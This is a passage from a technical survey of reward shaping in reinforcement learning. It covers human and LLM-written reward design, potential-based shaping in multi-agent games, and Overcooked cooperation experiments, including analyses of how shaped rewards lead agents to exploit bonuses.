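If the agent earns B only on its first arrival, it no longer gains by pacing. It collects the bonus once on either route, but two moves sooner on the direct one. Collecting it sooner adds (0.95² − 0.95⁴)B, or 0.088B, to the return, so the agent skips its own-colour gem only if B exceeds about 5.66. A one-time bonus can therefore be about nine times as large as a repeated one before it changes the best policy. As with the flags in the previous section, the state has to record whether the agent has already received the bonus.

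A one-time bonus is less safe when the event it rewards is not on the best route. Suppose a designer of Gems gives a bonus the first time an agent touches a purple gem, with or without its partner. An agent whose partner is not coming should collect gems of its own colour, worth 1 each. If the bonus is larger than 1, the agent will go to an equally distant purple gem first. This wastes one trip, whereas a repeatable bonus might keep the agent going back to purple gems for the whole episode.

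An event bonus can also become worth more than completing the task. In the StarCraft experiment by Yang and colleagues, a team could collect a large reward for damage in a battle that it went on to lose. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* distinguishes bonuses that the agent can collect only once, which may still change which route it prefers, from rewards for every step, which can also give it a reason to delay the end of the episode.

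### How people design rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning as they designed a reward for a small gridworld. Food is in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 moves, and the score is the number of moves on which the agent is not hungry. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each move. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

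The participants did not need any shaping, because every available algorithm could learn from the score, yet all but one added some. The researchers computed an approximately optimal policy for each submitted reward and measured its score. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the same score as the task reward. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 rewards, or 53%, therefore failed to describe the task in at least one layout.

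One participant gave the agent a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. There the agent gets 0.3 on most moves, whereas a trip to the food may leave it hungry and thirsty a long way from the water, where it would get −1 per move. On the smaller of the study's two boards, food and water can be nine moves apart, which gives the agent only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food before it becomes thirsty.

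Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged how good each condition was in itself, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over time. A sensible ranking of conditions can still make a bad reward, because the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time.

Designers often hope to catch such problems by trial and error, training an agent, looking at what it does and adjusting the reward. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by the same researchers, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. A reward designed this way may suit only the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. When they changed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves an estimate, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.11 with the old one, where 1 would mean identical rankings.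 The learning rate does not affect which policy is optimal, so the rankings must have changed because the agents learned differently or because of random variation between runs.

The participants' choices suggest a similar problem. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This share may overstate how often people tune a reward too closely to their algorithm, because a gap of four moves per 200-move episode with a single algorithm was enough to count.

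Heuristic shaping is also common in published research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of them used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from giving an unpredictable pedestrian more room. The researchers studied eight of the shaped rewards in detail, and none of the eight papers explicitly separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policies.

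Knox and colleagues were able to use the rewards from nine papers to compare crashing halfway through a drive with staying parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. Rewards for progress can easily have this effect. If a car earns 1 per metre and loses 100 in a crash, it gets 400 for driving 500 metres and crashing, and 0 for staying parked. It would earn more by arriving safely, so the best policy would not crash on purpose. But under such a reward, an agent that often crashes would have no reason to stay parked until it had learned to drive safely.

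The calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the nine papers was also about a racing video game, where crashes matter less. Even so, all nine rewards set a safety standard below the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues about their design process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues consider this reasonable for a separate shaping reward, because F is a training aid and can change without changing the task. They object to trial and error when a designer alters the task reward to make learning easier. They also recommend reporting returns with and without shaping, which would show whether a demonstrator with a high training return also has a high return under R.

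### When a language model writes the reward

Researchers increasingly ask language models to write reward functions, and the quality varies widely. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* measured the success of ten agents per condition in each of several gridworlds. On DoorKey-8×8, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without shaping and in 58.3% with a reward that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. The standard deviation of 47 percentage points indicates that most of these rewards worked either very well or hardly at all. Agents with a human-designed reward succeeded every time. In another gridworld, where the agent must get past lava, the model's rewards reduced success from 64.4% to 38.2%.

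The researchers then let the model revise its rewards up to three times. After a short training run, a program checked for typical faults. For example, it warned of possible reward hacking if an agent averaged a reward of more than 0.5 per episode but succeeded less than 20% of the time, as an agent that walks in circles would. Success on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6% when the model received these warnings and a list of common mistakes. It was 68.6% when the model received only the numerical results and a request for a better reward.

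The list of mistakes may account for much of this improvement. With the list but no specific warnings, success was 87.6%, which the experiment could not reliably distinguish from 97.6%. In a later test, the researchers gave three language models the same advice from the start and compared single attempts with revised ones on two tasks. None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The warnings can also be wrong. In a small test with three agents per condition, removing the warning about reward hacking raised success on another task from 71% to 100%.

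Other systems, such as Eureka, try many rewards. Eureka prompts a language model to write several reward functions, trains an agent on each and prompts the model to improve the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to press a button. Eureka's language model wrote eight rewards in one round, all of which passed the check for programming errors. After equal amounts of training, the best led to 89% success and the worst to none. The paper also reports tests of 30 ways to improve such systems, only four of which clearly helped. One was to select rewards by whether the trained agent completed the task, a measure that doesn't depend on the reward itself.

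### Checking a reward against the designer's preferences

A designer can find some faults in a reward without training an agent, by comparing the returns of a few sample behaviours. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a score for this purpose in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. A person first decides which behaviour is better in each of several recorded pairs. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs that the reward ranks the same way as the person, minus the share that it ranks the opposite way. It ranges from −1 to 1.

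In the detour example, a designer who cares only about R prefers the detour to the direct route, and either route to pacing between (0,0) and (1,0) forever. These preferences give three pairs:

- With a distance penalty of c = 0.1, the direct route has a return of 4.56, the detour 4.24 and pacing about −7. The reward disagrees with the designer only about the two routes, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.
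- With a bonus of b = 1 for each step closer and no charge for moving away, pacing is worth 10.26, the detour 9.94 and the direct route 8.85. The reward is wrong about both pairs that involve pacing, so the coefficient is −0.33.
- With potential-based shaping, all three returns rise by 4c and the coefficient is 1.

The result depends on which behaviours the designer thinks to include. If the designer had compared only the two routes, the bonus for approaching would have scored a perfect 1, because it favours the detour just as R does. Knox and colleagues suggest a check that can supply the missing comparison once an agent misbehaves. The designer takes a recording of the unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove the fault, and compares the two returns. If the faulty version has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the fault.

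Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on Lunar Lander, a task in which a craft has to land between two flags. The practitioners adjusted the weights of eight features to match the preferences of a domain expert, who was one of the researchers. All of them could see the returns of the sample recordings under their current weights, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and in 20% if not.

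The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only five participants worked without the coefficient. The reported spread of their results implies that one participant's reward worked nearly every time and the other four participants' rewards almost never did. The coefficient also did not save much labour, as participants who had it still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

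Automated systems can use a similar test. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the system CARD keeps recordings from earlier rounds and checks whether each new reward ranks the successful attempts above the failed ones. This can avoid training on a reward that would fail, but it requires a reliable way to tell success from failure.

The same paper gives a reason for caution about that requirement. Two of its researchers watched recordings of trained agents and rated how well they completed their tasks and how natural their behaviour looked. For simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for tasks such as walking and crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned about as much. Across all the tasks, the two raters' scores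 correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, so a direct comparison with human preferences can depend on whose preferences the designer uses.

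## Shaping several agents at once

When several agents learn together, potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, just as it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for a single agent. But the multi-agent result is much less useful for predicting what an expert will do. A single agent's optimal policies all have the same return, so which one it learns matters little for the task, whereas the equilibria of a game can have very different returns, and shaping can determine which one the agents reach.

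In Gems, for example, two agents that regularly meet on purple can be in equilibrium, and so can two that ignore it. Even if we know the experts are in equilibrium, we therefore cannot tell whether they will meet on purple.

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception. Lu and colleagues note that a player's expected payoff in these games is the same in every equilibrium.

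### Why the equilibria stay the same

The proof holds the policies of all agents but one fixed. The remaining agent, i, then faces a single-agent problem in which the others are part of the environment. If Φᵢ is its potential function and s₀ the starting state, shaping changes the return of each of its policies by the same amount:

agent i's return under R + F = agent i's return under R − Φᵢ(s₀).

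The agent's best responses to the other agents are therefore the same with and without shaping. The same argument applies to every agent, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of mutual best responses, so R and R + F have the same equilibria.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved this in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, and Lu and colleagues proved it independently. The condition for agent i involves only its own reward, so each agent can have a different potential, and the designer can leave some agents unshaped. An agent gains the same amount by deviating under R + F as under R, so agents that stop training slightly short of an equilibrium under R + F are equally short under R.

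An agent's potential can depend on the whole state, including the other agents' positions. In Gems, agent 1 could receive a shaping reward whenever agent 2 steps closer to purple, as long as agent 1 loses that reward when agent 2 moves away. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that the potential must not depend on the other agents' actions, and contrasts this kind of shaping with rewarding one agent when another does well.

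The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the contrast. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 0. Defecting is always better for the individual, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If the designer instead rewards each player with the sum of both payoffs, cooperating earns 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a defector. Mutual cooperation is now the only equilibrium. The designer may like this result, but the players would be demonstrating irrational behaviour under R.

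Conversely, Lu and colleagues proved that if the shaping is not potential-based, some dynamics and task rewards produce an equilibrium under R + F that is not an equilibrium under R. Their example is the three-state detour task from the single-agent proof. Player 1 chooses the route, and the other players' actions have no effect.

The other players in the example are bystanders, so it involves none of the problems that arise between agents. Bahrpeyma warns that arbitrary shaping of individual agents can encourage free-riding or "stabilise undesirable conventions". A small experiment by Devlin and Kudenko shows how a bonus can make two agents settle on a bad joint policy.

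### The coordination game

The game has two agents, six states and two actions, a and b. In the first state, s₁, agent 1 alone decides whether both agents go to s₂ or s₃. From s₂, they reach s₄ (payoff +10) if they choose the same action and s₅ (payoff −10) if they choose different ones. From s₃, they always reach s₆ (payoff +9).

Devlin and Kudenko count three equilibria: matching on a, matching on b, and taking the safe route through s₃. Miscoordination is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could switch to the safe route.

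The safe route is an equilibrium only if agent 2 would be unpredictable in s₂. If agent 1 can match agent 2's action with probability p, going to s₂ is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), which is more than 9 once p exceeds 0.95. An ε-greedy partner that picks a random action more than 10% of the time is unpredictable enough, so exploration during training can make the safe route better for agent 1.

The agents were ε-greedy Q-learners with a discount factor of 1. Devlin and Kudenko compared three groups and added a fourth whose bonuses were not potential-based. They ran each experiment 100 times for 100,000 episodes.

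| Group | Shaping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | None | Best equilibrium 72% of the time |
| Well shaped | Potentials of 5, 10 and 15 in s₁, s₂ and s₄ | Best equilibrium 100% of the time |
| Badly shaped | Potentials of 5, 10 and 15 in s₁, s₂ and s₅ | Safe equilibrium |
| Not potential-based | Bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering s₁, s₂ and s₅ | Miscoordination |

All other states had a potential or bonus of zero. After 2,000 episodes, the well-shaped agents were more likely to coordinate than the unshaped agents were at any point. The badly shaped agents settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, whereas the unshaped agents took about 29,000 to settle. The bad potential probably had this effect because it steered the agents towards s₅, where they lost 10, and agent 1 then learned to avoid s₂ altogether.

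The bonuses changed the game so that neither agent could gain by abandoning miscoordination. Excluding the bonus for s₁, which is the same on every route, miscoordination earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, matching earned 10 + 10 = 20 and the safe route earned 9.

However, the bonus for s₅ was twice the bad potential there. With a bonus of 15, miscoordination would have earned only 15 and would not have been an equilibrium. The experiment therefore shows that a large enough bonus can create a bad equilibrium, but it does not compare bonuses and potentials of equal size.

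### What happens when the game ends

Devlin and Kudenko's proof sums the shaping rewards over an infinite sequence of moves, but their game ends after a few, so the usual rule that the potential must be zero at the end applies here too. Lu and colleagues include this rule in their definition, and Grześ uses the same game to show why it is needed. If an episode ends on arrival in s₅ and that state has a large potential, the agents keep a reward for miscoordinating. With no discounting and a potential of zero elsewhere, miscoordination becomes an equilibrium once the potential of s₅ exceeds 20.

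Devlin and Kudenko do not state which potential they used at the end. The choice affects the agents' total training rewards as follows:

| Shaping | Matching | Safe route | Miscoordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | −10 |
| Either potential, set to zero at the end | 5 | 4 | −15 |
| Good potential, kept at the end | 20 | 4 | −15 |
| Bad potential, kept at the end | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Their episodes had three moves, one more than the agents needed to reach s₄, s₅ or s₆. The shaping cancelled out if the third move took the agents back to s₁ or to a final state with zero potential, but if it left them where they were, they kept the potential.

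The result for the badly shaped agents would hold either way, because a potential of 15 in s₅ is too small to make miscoordination an equilibrium. The 100% success of the well-shaped agents is less certain to hold. If they kept the potential, matching gave them 16 more reward than the safe route instead of 1 more, and this larger difference may be part of why they coordinated.

*MARS-RA* (2026) builds a potential from estimates of how much each agent contributes to a team, and explicitly sets that potential to zero in the terminal state.

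### How shaping selects an equilibrium

Devlin and Kudenko showed that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping with a potential and using it to set the initial value estimates also holds for several Q-learners. A lone agent that keeps exploring eventually corrects a bad estimate. When several agents learn together, each agent's estimates affect how it acts and therefore what the others experience, so an early estimate can become correct because the agents acted on it.

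In Gems, agents trained without shaping tend to stop going to purple because they rarely find their partner there early in training. A potential that rises towards purple can bring both agents there often enough to make the trip worthwhile. The task reward then gives them a reason to keep coming, even if the designer removes the shaping.

The same problem affects policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of deriving it from value estimates. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that these methods converge to a stable equilibrium if they start close enough to it, but that this does not determine which equilibrium they reach. They analyse a way to influence which one is reached without shaping, by having each agent's updates account for how its peers learn. Under certain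 conditions, this makes the agents more likely to get close enough to a chosen equilibrium to converge to it.

The effect of a potential is hard to predict even in a tiny game. In his thesis, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin (2013) reran the coordination game with a safe payoff of 5 and different learning settings. Unshaped agents now coordinated less than 10% of the time. A potential that favoured miscoordination improved on this more than one that favoured coordination. Devlin's explanation is that the miscoordination potential drew the agents into s₂, where they had a chance to discover the payoff of 10.

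Results in larger games are also mixed. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* found that shaping could change a team's final performance in simulated robot football, as well as how quickly it learned. In one football experiment in Devlin's thesis, two agents tried to win the ball from three opponents on a pitch 40 metres square. Shaped agents were better at first, but unshaped agents were significantly better after eight hours of training.

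### Which convention the demonstrations show

Shaping that satisfies the theorem can still determine which convention the experts demonstrate. With one potential, two experts in Gems may meet regularly on purple, while with another they may each collect their own colour. A learner that sees only one of these pairs has limited evidence about the rewards the other pair collects.

A potential can also leave part of the convention to chance. In the coordination game, matching on a and matching on b both lead to s₄, so a potential that depends only on the state adds the same shaping reward to each. Some runs may settle on a and others on b. If a designer pools equal numbers of recordings from both kinds of run, a cloned policy will choose each action half the time. Two such clones that go to s₂ and choose independently will match in half their attempts and earn 0 on average, although every expert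 they copied earned 10.

Recording only unshaped agents does not avoid the problem if their partners were shaped. Devlin and Kudenko cite an earlier experiment by Babes and Littman in which a shaped agent led an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward. In Gems, a designer could shape agent 1 to approach purple and leave agent 2 unshaped. Agent 2 might then find agent 1 at purple often enough to learn to join it. Agent 2 would have trained only on R, but its recordings would show a convention that came from agent 1's shaping. Agent 1 might also give up on purple before agent 2 learns to join it, and both would then go back to their own colours.

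### Choosing an equilibrium on purpose

A designer may reply that reaching a better equilibrium is the purpose of shaping. Without shaping, the agents in the coordination game missed the best outcome in more than a quarter of cases. Devlin emphasises that any behaviour shaped agents learn is one they could also have learned without shaping. The argument is strong when all agents share one payoff, because a better equilibrium is then better for everyone. Demonstrations of two agents matching for a payoff of 10 are also more useful to a learner than demonstrations of the safe route, which yields 9.

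The argument is weaker when the agents have different goals. Suppose two agents meet at a doorway wide enough for one, and each would rather go first. Either order can be an equilibrium, and R may not favor either. If a potential leads agent 1 to go first, the recordings will show agent 2 giving way, although nothing in the task requires that order.

Designers can also use shaping to express preferences that R leaves out. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, training teams of eleven in a football simulator that rewarded only goals. Their potential used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare an image of the current play with an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics".

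Teams trained with different fixed instructions played in different styles. An instruction favouring attack led to many shots and a high shot success rate, while one favouring dribbling led to many successful passes. The researchers then had a second model choose a new instruction at intervals during training. This produced a more balanced style and, in the harder of two settings, a higher win rate than the comparison methods.

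All these teams had the same task reward, so R alone cannot explain the differences in style. But the differences may not reflect different equilibria, because training stopped after about 28 million steps and some teams may still have been far from any equilibrium.

### Preserving the ranking of trajectories

Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every trajectory from a given start, so it preserves the differences between their returns. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) prove that a weaker condition is enough in some games. The condition is that each agent's new reward ranks all trajectories in the same order as the original. They call such rewards total-order equivalent.

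The proof again holds the other agents' policies fixed. If the environment and the other agents' policies are deterministic, each plan that agent i might follow leads to a single trajectory. Its best responses are the plans whose trajectories rank highest, so any reward that ranks trajectories the same way has the same best responses. If this holds for every agent and all fixed policies of the others, the equilibria are the same too.

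The argument fails when there is randomness, because an agent then has to compare average payoffs, which depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their ranking. In the coordination game, changing the payoff for miscoordination from −10 to 8.5 leaves the order of the three outcomes unchanged. But if agent 2 chooses at random in s₂, going there is now worth (10 + 8.5)/2 = 9.25 on average, more than the safe payoff of 9, so the safe route is no longer an equilibrium. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it adds the same constant to every return, and therefore to every average.

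ARMS, the method that Abboud and Gal built on this result, replaces the task reward with a learned one. A neural network learns from pairs of recorded segments to give a higher total reward to the segment that ranks higher under the original reward. Training encourages this ranking but does not ensure it, so the theorem's guarantee does not strictly apply to the learned reward.

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a 20-by-20 grid where agents had to reach a series of goals without colliding. The original reward was 0.01 for each waypoint an agent entered along its planned path, delivered every 20 moves. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms, ARMS agents accumulated about 2,156 of the original reward by the end of training, compared with 1,307 for agents trained with a distance-based potential and 1,213 for agents trained without shaping.

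Yet these ARMS agents hardly ever reached their goals. All 16 together averaged about 0.5 goals per 256-move episode. Abboud and Gal observed that agents could exploit the shaping by moving back and forth, collecting a small reward on half their moves. With much more exploration during training, the average rose to about 8. On unseen maps, these agents also collided about a third less often than unshaped ones.

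Pacing back and forth also scored highly under the original reward, because that reward counted waypoints and not goals. A learned reward that ranked behaviors exactly as the original did would have had the same fault.

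## Shaped and unshaped experts compared in practice

Small examples show how shaping can affect an expert, but not how much it matters in larger tasks. Much of the practical evidence comes from a gridworld version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen.

### The kitchen and its bonuses

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version to study cooperation between people and trained agents (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). The cooks carry onions to a pot, which starts cooking when it holds three. The soup is ready 20 moves later, and a cook carries it in a dish to the serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20, the only reward in the game.

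The game has five standard kitchens, which differ in how much the cooks depend on each other. Each cook can make and serve soup alone in Asymmetric Advantages, but neither can in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a loop and block each other if they go in opposite directions.

One delivery takes at least nine interactions in the right places: three to pick up onions, three to put them in the pot, and one each to take a dish, collect the soup and serve it. Agents that act at random rarely complete the sequence. Carroll and colleagues therefore added bonuses for putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking, and picking up a soup.

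*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses shaping bonuses of typical size, which come with the software library JaxMARL. An agent gets 3 for each ingredient it puts in a pot, 3 for picking up a plate and 5 for picking up a finished soup. Agents thus earn 17 in bonuses for a three-ingredient soup before they earn 20 for delivering it.

These bonuses are heuristic because the agents keep them whether or not they deliver the soup. If the agents deliver every soup they make, the bonuses do little harm, since each soup is worth 37 instead of 20. But the agents also earn bonuses for soups they never deliver. A pair that finishes 12 soups and delivers 9 earns 12 × 17 + 9 × 20 = 384, while a pair that finishes and delivers 10 earns only 370, even though the second pair does better under R, by 200 to 180.

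The plate bonus could cause more trouble if it applied to any plate at any time. A cook could then put a plate on a counter and pick it up again on alternate moves, earning 600 over 400 moves, as much as from 30 deliveries. Designers usually attach conditions to prevent this. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, count a dish pickup as useful only if no dish is lying on a counter and the cooks have taken fewer dishes than there are soups.

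### Annealing and what it leaves behind

Designers commonly anneal the bonuses in Overcooked, lowering the weight w on F steadily from 1 to 0 while the agents keep updating the same policies on R + wF. Any training after that uses R alone. With the JaxMARL bonuses, a delivered soup would be worth 37 at the start of annealing, 28.5 halfway through and 20 at the end.

Annealing removes the incentive to exploit a bonus. Suppose a pair of agents can either deliver ten soups, for a reward of 200 + 170w, or use the plate trick, for 600w. The trick earns more reward until w falls below about 0.47, just over halfway through training. After that, delivering soup earns more, but agents that have spent the first half of training moving plates may not have learned to make it.

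The time left for such corrections varies. In one set of experiments, Carroll and colleagues trained small populations of agents that played with one another. The bonuses reached zero after 3 million of the 8 million steps in Cramped Room, but only after 7 million in Forced Coordination.

Agents may keep a convention they learned early even after a long period of training on R alone. Suppose two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen deliver ten soups if both walk clockwise, eleven if both walk anticlockwise and four if they walk in opposite directions, with a reward of 20 per soup. If the bonuses favour clockwise at first, both cooks may learn to walk that way. Once the bonuses are gone, a cook that turns around alone reduces the pair's reward from 200 to 80. Both therefore keep walking clockwise, although they would earn more under R if they switched together.

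To test whether this happens, a researcher could train some pairs with bonuses that favour one convention and others with bonuses that favour another, anneal the bonuses, and continue training on R until behaviour stops changing. If the two groups still differed, the early shaping would have had a lasting effect. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues ran this test.

Both studies found rigid conventions in agents trained with bonuses. Carroll and colleagues observed that agents trained with copies of themselves (*self-play*) usually expected traffic in Coordination Ring to flow in one direction for each part of the task. The agents kept colliding with human partners until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while people filled the other.

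Shaping may have had little to do with these habits, since self-play can produce arbitrary conventions without it. Kang and colleagues trained ten self-play pairs per kitchen with the same rewards, then swapped partners between pairs. The average score fell from 287 to 41 in Coordination Ring and from 200 to 10 in Forced Coordination. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks hardly need each other, it went from 500 to 499. The same bonuses had evidently led to incompatible conventions in different runs, which suggests that chance plays a large part.

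Another experiment by Carroll and colleagues gives weak evidence that early habits can change if the partner does. Some agents started in self-play and then gradually switched to playing with a model of a human cook. In Asymmetric Advantages, these agents learned to use both pots. However, they spent only the first million steps entirely in self-play, so the one-pot habit may never have formed. The bonuses were also shrinking during the switch, which makes it hard to separate their effect from that of the new partner.

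### Event rewards that stay in place

Some researchers keep event rewards throughout training because they want agents with different habits. Yu and colleagues did this to prepare an agent for human partners, who may not care only about the score. Their method, *hidden-utility self-play*, trains agents in pairs. One agent maximises the task reward, while its partner maximises a hidden reward, a randomly weighted sum of events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. Yu and colleagues then train a final agent to cooperate with many such partners.

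The hidden rewards are based largely on the same events that Yu and colleagues used for shaping. A reward for picking up a dish can therefore be a training aid in one experiment and a partner's lasting preference in another. The two uses differ in the reward's weight and in whether it remains at the end of training.

In the Distant Tomato kitchen, onion soup and tomato soup both give a reward of 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice. A soup that mixes the two gives no reward. Every partner in a pool trained on the game's own reward made onion soup. An agent trained with that pool never learned to help with tomatoes and spoiled its partner's tomato soups by adding onions.

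The researchers then paired their agents with a simple program that kept putting tomatoes in the pot. The agent trained with hidden-utility partners scored 278 on average, or about 14 soups. Agents from three methods that trained partners only on the game's reward scored between 16 and 23, or about one soup. The event rewards evidently produced partners with habits that the task reward alone did not, and the final agent learned to work with those habits.

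Another program can recognise these habits. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, trained a model that chooses its actions after looking at its last five episodes with a partner. They tested it with three partners from hidden-utility training: one penalised for standing still, one rewarded for standing still, and one heavily penalised for taking dishes. When the researchers suddenly replaced one partner with another, CooT needed one to six episodes to reach its usual performance with the new partner.

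Different rewards can produce the same habit, so observing a habit is not enough to tell exactly which reward produced it. A designer who changes a bonus may therefore see a new habit or no change at all. Yu and colleagues found that many of their random rewards led to similar policies, so they compared how often each partner triggered each event and kept only partners that differed clearly. Without this filter, the final agent did considerably worse in two of three kitchens.

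McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, used event rewards to let people steer an agent directly. They trained a single policy whose input includes three reward weights, one each for delivering a soup, putting an onion in the pot and plating a soup. They drew new random weights for each training episode, so the policy learned to adjust its behavior to them. Human players could later set each weight to −1 ("discourage"), 0 ("neutral") or 1 ("encourage").

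In this version, each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 1, so the weights are large relative to it. With the onion weight at −1, an agent that fills a pot by itself loses 3 to gain 1, so it does better to leave the onions to its partner. With the delivery weight at −1, an agent gets nothing overall for serving a soup but still gets 1 when its partner serves one. The weights can therefore determine how the cooks divide the work.

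Participants found their partners more effective and more enjoyable when they could set the weights. This suggests that they noticed the changes in behaviour, although people may also like being in control. The same technique could be useful for recording demonstrations, because a designer could first set all three weights to zero. The policy would then pursue the task reward, although it might still follow conventions it had learned under other weights.

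Hidden-utility self-play and behaviour weights are both evidence about rewards that are still active when the agent acts. For example, Wang and colleagues list settings for most of their kitchens in which taking an onion from the dispenser was worth −20, 0 or 10, and in some cases the reward for deliveries was cut to a tenth. A bonus of 3 that disappears during training could affect the trained agent's behaviour much less, or not at all.

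### What agents lose without shaping

Wang and colleagues also compared agents trained with and without the usual bonuses. They used hidden-utility self-play (HSP) and maximum-entropy population training (MEP), two methods that train an agent with a varied pool of partners. MEP encourages the partners to behave differently from one another. The partners came from an existing collection, so the comparison appears to concern only the agents that learned to cooperate with them. The table gives average scores with unfamiliar partners in episodes of 200 moves.

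| Kitchen | HSP with bonuses | HSP without | MEP with bonuses | MEP without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 134.0 | 130.9 | 127.4 | 133.5 |
| Coordination Ring | 41.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 | 4.6 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 29.4 | −1.9 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 21.4 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Bothway Coordination | 55.0 | 41.8 | 22.8 | 13.1 |

In Coordination Ring, agents trained without bonuses delivered less than one soup per episode on average, while those trained with them delivered about two. In Asymmetric Advantages, the bonuses made almost no difference, probably because a cook there can find the reward without much help from its partner. Each figure averages only three training runs, and some of the smaller differences are unreliable. For instance, the scores for HSP without bonuses in Bothway Coordination had a standard deviation of 37.

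The comparison is good evidence that shaping helps agents become competent, but it measures only scores, and two agents with the same score could have quite different habits. The annealing also lasted for all 10 million steps of training, so the bonuses reached zero only at the end. The agents therefore had no training on R alone to correct anything the bonuses had taught them.

CooT outperformed both methods on average, and Wang and colleagues describe it as relying only on the task reward. But CooT learns by copying the actions of agents that had already learned to play well with particular partners. If those agents trained with bonuses, CooT may have benefited from the shaping, or picked up habits from it, without receiving any bonuses itself.

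### Imitating shaped and unshaped experts

In *GRIDTOPIX*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) make the most direct comparison of shaped and unshaped experts as teachers. They wanted to train agents that see only camera images, which is hard because such agents have to learn to see and plan at the same time. They first trained experts in simplified versions of the same environments, where the experts received the relevant facts directly, and then trained agents that saw only images to imitate these experts.

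The researchers used three tasks. In the first, one agent finds its way to a point in a building. In the second, two agents carry a piece of furniture to a target. In the third, three footballers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. For each task, one expert trained with a reward for progress and another with what the researchers call a *terminal* reward, given only at the end for achieving the goal.

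| Task and measure | Terminal expert | Shaped expert | Imitator of terminal expert | Imitator of shaped expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, success | 94.2% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Furniture moving, success | 56% | 76.3% | 24.6% | 62.0% |
| Football, average score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Imitators of shaped experts did better in all three tasks, though only slightly in navigation and football. In furniture moving, the gap between the imitators was 37 percentage points, compared with 20 between the experts, so the shaped expert was apparently easier to imitate as well as more successful. One possible reason is that its episodes were shorter, at about 110 actions per agent compared with 139 for the terminal expert, which gave an imitator fewer chances to go wrong.

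Part of the gap evidently came from a poorly chosen penalty that held back the unshaped expert. Both furniture experts received small penalties for each step, for failed actions and for failing to coordinate. When Jain and colleagues removed the penalty for failed actions from the terminal reward, the unshaped expert's success rose to 66.8% and its imitator's to 44.5%. This change closed more than half of the gap between the two experts' imitators without adding any reward for progress.

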